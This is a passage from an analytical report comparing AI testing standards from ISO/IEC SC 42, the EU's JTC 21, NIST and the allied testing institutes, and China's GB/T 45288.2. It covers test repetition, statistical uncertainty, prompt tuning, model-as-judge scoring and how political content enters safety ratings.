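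JTC 21 has adopted some SC 42 texts and written others of its own. It adopted ISO/IEC 22989, on concepts and terminology, as a European standard in 2023. It drafted a separate text, prEN 18286, for the Act's quality management duties, and this went out for public comment in October 2025. It also began its own standard on risk management. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act requires the provider of each high-risk system to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

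Europe and China both accept SC 42's vocabulary but write their own rules on risk where domestic law has specific requirements. The EU does so to protect fundamental rights and China partly to regulate political content, so their rules could diverge further even though they share many terms.

Sankaran (2025), in *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, compares ISO standards with the Act and finds that they cover many of the same subjects, including data quality, bias and risk management. Sankaran, who works for Tata Consultancy Services, says the standards' main weakness outside strict regulatory systems is that they are voluntary. The comparison is by subject, and a standard can address bias without specifying a test that would satisfy a European regulator.

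The most capable general-purpose models come under different provisions. Until harmonised standards exist for them, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. According to a guide from the allied testing network, the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (the result still holds under real conditions) and reproducibility (others can repeat the test). European rules can therefore change how developers test these models before SC 42 has finished a suitable standard.

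### What NIST and the allied institutes use

The American and allied testing bodies have mostly built on each other's work. In January 2026, NIST's CAISI released AI 800-2, a draft of practices for automated benchmark tests, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the practices come from CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, and from measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. NIST also reports that the preliminary consensus from the network's San Diego meeting reflects much of CAISI's work, including this draft.

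In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with its first guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide takes its three design principles (comparability, external validity and cost control) from the NIST draft. It refers readers to British advice on drawing out a model's capabilities, a Singaporean starter kit and a protocol from METR. None of the 27 works in its bibliography is an ISO, IEC or ITU standard.

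The network's experts evidently did not need the general advice in TS 42119-2 to write their own procedure. They did not cite it, although it had been on sale for eight months by then. They may still have read it, and several of them may sit on national committees.

NIST intends its planned "zero draft" on AI testing to integrate with current and future ISO/IEC testing standards. The draft would provide a general framework for choosing test methods. NIST asked reviewers of the outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, how the approach would fit existing ISO/IEC guidance. The project has moved slowly. In August 2026, NIST still listed only an outline on testing, while the pilot's other text, on documenting models and datasets, had reached a public draft.

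Another NIST project could make tests more varied. On 7 August 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organisations would use the framework's four stages to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones. This would help a company find out whether a product works in its own business, but it would be less useful to a foreign institute that wanted to compare the company's result with another.

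So far, methods have passed mainly from the allied institutes to SC 42, as with Singapore's Part 8 proposal. If SC 42 publishes a text close to that proposal, the allied institutes may already follow much of it. The standard would then change little for them and more for laboratories outside the network, including Chinese ones.

### Whether frontier developers use the standards

In September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, welcomed NIST's testing project and offered its member companies' expertise (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, 2025). This shows that the companies want to influence a standard that may later go to an international committee. It is weaker evidence that they would change their own tests to follow it.

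Management standards have progressed further. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that China has also adopted. Like other management certificates, this one does not show customers which benchmarks the company ran or how often it repeated them.

Developers' system cards would be the best place to look for an effect on testing, but it has not been established whether any 2026 card cites an ISO/IEC or ITU testing standard. Developers had few relevant documents to cite. TS 42119-2 and the two ITU Recommendations are general, and ISO/IEC listed Part 8, the document closest to what the cards report, as still under development in mid-2026.

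Citing a standard in a model card would prove little by itself, because a developer could follow TS 42119-2 without changing a single benchmark. It would be stronger evidence if the developer used the card to report something it had previously left out, such as the number of attempts per prompt, and named a standard as the reason.

### A Chinese and an allied procedure compared

GB/T 45288.2 and the allied network's guide both cover testing what large models can do, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a capability test with a safety test. The closest international text is Part 8, but only its proposal is public.

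| | GB/T 45288.2 | Allied network's guide | Part 8 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers assess | Understanding and generation of text, images, audio and video | Mainly the capabilities of language models | Quality, including safety, of systems that answer in text |
| Number of test items | At least 200 per ability | Enough for statistical power, within the budget | No minimum |
| Repetition | Three runs, averaged | Several trials per item, with the number documented | Not fixed |
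| Using a model as judge | Allowed, with human review | Allowed, after checks against human judgements | Not specified |
| Adjusting prompts to the model | No rule | Allowed, on items kept apart from the final test | Not specified |
| Statistical uncertainty | No rule | Standard errors or intervals | Methods for analysing results, without details |

The Chinese and allied procedures have much in common. Both have testers write down the scoring rules, repeat the test and keep people involved when a model marks the answers. Both also allow public test items and address the problem of old ones. Chinese testers must combine open datasets with their own and update them regularly, while the network advises evaluators to consider whether a model has trained on the questions and suggests keeping questions or answers private.

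The network and GB/T 45288.2 differ most on how to prompt the model. The network wants evaluators to try different instructions and settings if the aim is to find out what a model can do. To keep this from inflating the result, evaluators should adjust the prompts on one set of items and report the score from another. GB/T 45288.2 has no step for adjusting prompts, so a model might score lower in a Chinese test simply because nobody had looked for one that suited it.

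They also differ on uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly in each of three runs. A Chinese laboratory would report 75 percent. An evaluator following the network's guide would add a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 69 to 81 percent, assuming the questions are a random sample of the relevant kind. Repeating the test reduces the error from variation in the model's answers, but not the error from using only 200 questions. If another laboratory with different questions gave a second model 79 percent, the two results would be too close to show which model was better.

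Political content enters the tests when people score the answers. Under GB/T 45288.2, reviewers rate answers from one to five on eight dimensions, including relevance, truthfulness and harmfulness. The standard defines harmful content to include anything inconsistent with China's core socialist values. A British reviewer could use the relevance scale but would give different marks for harmfulness. The network's guide avoids this problem because it leaves out tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave.

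Still, a laboratory could satisfy both procedures at once. It could run each test three times, have people check the judge and publish the interval. It would mainly need more items. The network suggests keeping 20 to 30 percent of the items for the final test. The Chinese standard requires 200 items per ability for the reported score, so a laboratory following both would need about 670 to 1,000 items per ability in total. The network treats these shares as a rule of thumb, so an evaluator with many items could use a smaller share for adjusting prompts.

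Such a laboratory would probably also comply with Part 8, because the proposal sets so few requirements. Both sides could therefore accept Part 8 easily, but neither would have to change its procedure. Chinese laboratories would have to change theirs if SC 42 added the network's rules on uncertainty and on separating test items, and some allied evaluators would have to if it added the Chinese minimum of 200 items.

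### Shared benchmarks without a common standard

Chinese and Western testers already share some practices through public benchmarks. *认知对齐·场景深耕·生态协同*, a Chinese paper for the World Internet Conference's think-tank programme, describes the wide use of MMLU, AIME and GPQA, which are American tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Developers use them because other developers do and because a familiar score helps sell a model.

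According to the same paper, some leading benchmarks have ended up in models' training data. A standard could give testers a common way to check for such leaks, which a benchmark's popularity does not provide.

Some Chinese and Western experts want to go further. In November 2026, more than eight years after SC 42 began meeting, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* put coordinated safety evaluations with comparable, reviewable results first on a list of five tasks for international cooperation. One of its leaders is from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and another is from Cambridge. Its contributors include staff from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and Britain's BSI.
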